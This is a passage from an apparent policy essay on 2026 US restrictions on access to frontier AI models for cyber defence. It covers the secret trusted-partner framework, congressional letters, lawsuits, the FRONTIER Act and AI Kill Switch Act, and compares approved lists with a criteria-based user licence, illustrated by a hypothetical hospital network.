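| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues over the export controls | It dropped the case when access returned |
| July | Members of the House question Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls | He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the action against Anthropic |
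| 3 August | Five senators send nine questions | Basic questions were still open in mid-October |
| 1 September | The advocacy group Protect Democracy sues for the framework | The government released 132 heavily redacted pages, then refused on 30 October to release the framework |
| 9 September | A coalition asks the president to publish the framework | The text remains secret |

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the senators, all Democrats, asked six senior officials for the standards behind any restriction, the legal authority for it and the names of the officials responsible. They also asked whether a company gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal. Finally, they asked how officials record informal demands that developers change a model, especially when the alternative is an export control. If officials make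 such demands by phone and keep no record, a later request for documents cannot uncover them.

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This would have let officials answer Congress without revealing anything to attackers. The senators could not compel an answer because they belonged to the minority party. Officials may have replied in private, but Conner wrote on 13 October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

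Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised the September coalition with the Center for Democracy and Technology and says it had 28 members from the left and right. The coalition told the president in a letter that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models, as quoted by Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The organisers called the framework the only federal check on AI models before release and argued that Congress needed to see it while considering legislation. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

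Kessler's appearance before the House committee produced more information than either letter. Conner has called for hearings on both the Anthropic controls and the GPT-5.6 preview. In June, the Brennan Center called Congress "missing in action", since only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models.

Lawsuits over particular restrictions are likely to fail because courts seldom decide difficult cases before such restrictions end. Those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks. Once access returns, a customer like Legion LegalTech has little left to sue for. The government can then impose a similar restriction on the next model, even though no judge has ruled on the earlier restriction.

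Protect Democracy's lawsuit doesn't have this problem, because the framework stays secret after any single restriction ends. A judge in such a case can read the withheld documents in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. Even if the group wins, it may not learn who the trusted partners are, because the seven-page framework may not name them. The government could also argue that the customer lists that developers submitted are confidential business information, which has its own exemption.

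## How licensing by published criteria would differ

Under a criteria-based licence, any organisation that met published conditions could use the restricted version of a model, and would lose access if it broke them. The conditions would cover who the organisation is, how well it protects its accounts, what it wants the model for, and whether it accepts logging of its requests. Officials would not rank applicants or limit how many could qualify.

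The main argument for such a licence is that organisations know their own systems better than officials do. Thousands of them have software to repair. A list can include only those that officials or developers have already thought of, but any organisation can apply for a licence. Officials would check facts about each applicant, as they do for the register of dangerous pathogens, instead of ranking applicants by how much they deserve access. If officials refused a qualified applicant for political reasons, the applicant could point to the conditions it had met.

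### Testing the model and testing the user

Officials have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and then whether a particular organisation is fit to use it. They can keep the evidence for the first decision secret and still publish the rules for the second. The NSA could keep testing models against a classified benchmark and publish only the result, for example that a new model belongs in the restricted class. The published conditions for using models in that class wouldn't need to mention the benchmark.

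Publishing results would gradually reveal the threshold. If officials restricted one model and cleared a slightly weaker one, anyone who tested both could infer that the threshold lay between them. But the benchmark tasks, which most need protecting, would stay secret.

A developer that disagreed with the result could take its case to a reviewer with a security clearance. Customers could apply for a licence during the dispute. Each licence would cover a class of models, so an organisation that already held one could use each new model in that class from the day of its release.

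### A hospital network applies for a licence

A hypothetical network of six hospitals has a security team of five. Unlike most hospitals, it could make good use of direct access to a restricted model, because its programmers wrote the software that sends prescriptions from the wards to the pharmacy. A scan has found a possible flaw in that software. The team asks the public model for an exploit to test whether an intruder could change a dose, but the model's safety classifier blocks the request.

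The network applies online, giving its legal name and registration number, the names of three people who will use the model, and a list of the systems they will test. It attests that these people log in with hardware keys, that it has checked their backgrounds, and that it will keep any exploit on computers with no connection to the wards. It also agrees to let the developer log every request.

An examiner checks these statements. The examiner could be an official or an employee of a private firm that the government inspects. State health officials can confirm that the hospitals exist. The network proves that it controls a server by placing a code from the examiner on that server, much as website owners do to prove that a domain is theirs. Intelligence agencies separately search their records for the network, its suppliers and the three users.

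Officials have ten working days to decide. The rules also have to cover missed deadlines. If silence counted as approval, a spy could gain access during a busy week, but if it counted as refusal, officials could reject anyone by doing nothing. A better rule might send late applications straight to the appeal panel, where officials would have to explain the delay.

Suppose the examiner refuses because one of the three users shares an account with a contractor. The examiner states in writing which condition the network failed, so the network gives the user a separate account and reapplies. If the refusal were really based on secret intelligence about the contractor, officials could still cite the condition on outside access without saying how they knew. The network might then be unable to contest the refusal, so the appeal panel would need a member cleared to see the evidence.

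Once the network had its licence, the developer would watch for requests that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would allow forty questions about the pharmacy program, but if a user asked the model to attack another company's payment system, it would suspend that user until the network explained. Officials would see only the suspicious cases, which matters to a hospital because its requests might contain patient data.

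The licence lasts a year. To renew it, the network updates its lists of users and systems and shows that people who have left no longer have access. Officials can tighten or relax the conditions at renewal as models change.

If a hardware key goes missing and someone starts requesting exploits at three in the morning, the developer cuts off access immediately, and officials review the suspension within a week. They can permanently withdraw the licence only if they find that the network broke a condition. A network that promptly reports a lost key should regain access after replacing the key, because otherwise licence holders would have a reason to hide losses.

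The network can appeal a refusal or withdrawal to a panel outside the agency, which has 30 days to decide, and then to a court.

### The same network under selection by name

Under a list like those of June 2026, the network would have no application form to fill in, and it might spend too little on AI for any developer to nominate it. Its managers could write to the agencies or hire a lobbyist. If they heard nothing, they wouldn't know whether anyone had noticed the shared account, so they would have no particular reason to fix it.

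Selection by name has advantages. If an intelligence agency learned that criminals were about to attack hospitals in a region, officials could approve their network the same afternoon. They could also approach people who would never apply, such as two volunteers who maintain software found in many medical devices. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 26 June cleared more than 100 organisations at once, and an office that examined applications one by one could not have done that in a day.

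A licensing scheme could keep some of this speed if officials could invite applicants and issue temporary licences in an emergency. The temporary licences would have to expire, and their holders would then have to meet the same conditions as everyone else.

### What the published proposals would change

Most published proposals concern the rules for developers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing the June restrictions as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In his 26 June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he complained that nobody knew the requirements for getting licensed, and that even the administration didn't seem to know what safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. He was writing about developers, but customers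 could have made the same complaint.

Anthropic also focused on developers. On 12 June it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Later that month it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. It said cyber defenders need certainty about access, but proposed no conditions for defenders to meet.

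OpenAI objected to making government approval of its customers the default. Quartz reported that the company wanted to agree on consistent procedures for assessing and releasing future models. OpenAI had also published a plan for federal law. According to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would turn recent state laws on AI developers into a national law that overrides the states, strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre, and prepare the country for attacks. That summary includes no method for choosing the customers for a restricted model.

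Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants any use of that power to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. These safeguards would apply whichever law the president relied on, and would also cover restrictions on open-weight models. They would mainly protect developers, but an excluded customer could benefit from disclosure and might be able to sue.

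Two bills from July go into more detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first with four other House members (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as helping someone build a cyber weapon that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so Commerce could use one to create something like an approved list. But it would have to follow a procedure:

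- Before a provisional order, Commerce normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide the case within 30 days of the request, share the information it relied on, and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days unless Commerce makes new ones. Commerce has to publish it and justify any redactions.
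- A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

These rules might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. The June ban lasted 19 days, so a provisional order of the same length could have ended before Commerce had to make a decision at a hearing. Commerce wouldn't have had to publish the order, and courts could have heard only constitutional claims against it. But Commerce would have had to tell Congress its reasons within three days, and it would normally have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the jailbreak before issuing the order. David Sacks says Anthropic refused an informal request to fix it, and a formal notice would at least have left a record of what each side said.

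The bill would bar officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's first letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and officials could argue that this is a different reason. The request to OpenAI might fall under the ban, which covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release. However, the bill would respond by making the request unenforceable, and OpenAI complied without any enforcement.

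The FRONTIER Act gives an excluded customer no hearing. It does contain a criteria-based licence for auditors, and a licence for users could copy much of it. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed firm to assess their safety practices at least every six months. To get a licence, the firm would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. It would lose the licence if, among other things, its plan proved misleading or its methods became obsolete. Officials would write the detailed conditions after public comment.

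The second bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to shut down a system, or to suspend an account or user, after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal, and the developer could go to a federal appeals court. The bill would give a suspended user notice where practicable but no appeal.

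*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill partly as a response to Commerce having to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos. The bill probably wouldn't have applied to that case, because it applies only after an incident, such as a model's unintended behaviour killing ten people, and it excludes structured testing. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, and no public account connects it to any harm.

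Dario Amodei's proposals concern developers only. His June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four kinds of danger, and the government could block its release, with protections against political favouritism. His November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and slower development at the frontier. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

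The FAA certifies aircraft, but it also licenses pilots, who know in advance which tests they must pass and can appeal if they lose their licence. The comparison suggests that all these AI proposals lack a similar system for the companies that use the models, because they cover only the models themselves.

### Objections to a licence

Licensing could be too slow. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days after it became law to write the rules for auditors, but Moonshot published an open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5 only 148 days after Mythos 5 came out. Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow. To have licensing ready in time, Congress would have to create the licence before the next dangerous model appeared.

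Applications could then pile up, as they have at Anthropic. If 2,000 organisations applied in the first month and 20 examiners each handled five a week, the last applicant would wait 20 weeks. Private examiners could shorten the queue, and officials could skip checks that a bank or hospital regulator had already made. Officials might still need a short list of the most urgent cases for the first few weeks.

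Kristian Stout of ICLE warns that review with classified standards can "grow teeth later", and fears that future officials could use it to pressure developers over lawful content. A law could reduce this risk by specifying which licence conditions are allowed and applying them only to hacking functions, so nobody would need a licence for ordinary work. Stout also argues that security depends on spreading useful capability widely, "not concentrating it in a few government-blessed intermediaries". Licensing would spread it more widely than a short list of approved companies, though less widely than the open release he would probably prefer.

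Large firms could also shape the conditions to suit themselves. Even a reasonable-sounding rule, such as requiring every licence holder to have security staff on duty around the clock, would exclude the hospital network with its team of five. Public comment would give small organisations a chance to object, although large firms have more lawyers to write comments. Annual figures on approvals by size of organisation would help reveal the problem. The FRONTIER Act requires a similar yearly report on barriers to entry for auditors.

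Even fair conditions cost small organisations more relative to their size. A big bank probably has the hardware keys and background checks already, while a hospital network might have to spend $60,000 on them. If the network has only one exploit to test, it would be better off hiring a licensed security firm. A firm that spent the same $60,000 and had 30 such clients would need to recover only $2,000 from each. But attackers would have a strong reason to break into that firm.

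Some applicants will lie. Officials can catch an invented company fairly easily, but a real business that secretly works for a criminal gang is harder to spot. Proof of control works well for servers but badly for source code, because anyone can download an open-source browser's code and claim to be repairing it. Officials could limit such work to the project's maintainers, but that would shut out independent researchers.

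A wider scheme will also lose more accounts to intruders, so it depends on good monitoring. If each organisation again has a 1% chance of losing an account in three months, a list of 100 would lose about one in that time, and 1,000 licence holders would lose about ten. If the developer took 30 days to notice each intruder, intruders would get about 30 days of use under the list. They would get no more than that under the licence if the developer noticed each one within three days.

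Finally, licensing cannot control foreign developers or open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover later models trained largely on a restricted model's outputs. But the orders would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so they would not apply to a Chinese laboratory working independently.

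This objection applies more strongly to a list, whose main benefit is delay, than to a licence, which also gives more defenders better tools. But a licence becomes mostly a burden once attackers can download an equally good model. Officials should therefore have to review the restricted class whenever an open-weight model seems to match it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in December would have triggered a review of the restrictions on Mythos 5. Officials might still have kept some of them, because those results came only from simulated networks.

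### The four ways of releasing a model compared

The licence entries in this table are predictions, because nobody has yet run such a scheme for AI users. The other entries are based mainly on what happened in 2026.

| Way of releasing the model | Speed | Coverage of defenders | Leakage | Reviewability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, with safeguards | Immediate | Everyone, but the safeguards block exploit-writing and some harmless work | Anyone can try to jailbreak it | Outsiders can test the safeguards, but the developer decides what they block |
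| To users the developer has checked | Two days to more than two weeks at Anthropic | Applicants that meet the developer's conditions, plus those it invites | Moderate, with monitoring of each account | Published conditions and a chance to reapply, but no independent appeal |
| To an approved list | Fast for organisations officials already know; no known way in for others | Mostly large firms and developers' existing customers, though their patches reach many others | Fewest accounts to steal, but each is valuable | Very little while the criteria and names are secret |
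| To holders of a criteria-based licence | Months to set up, then immediate for existing holders and a few weeks for new applicants | Any organisation that qualifies and applies | Probably more stolen accounts than a list, so it depends on fast detection | Written reasons, an independent appeal and access to a court |
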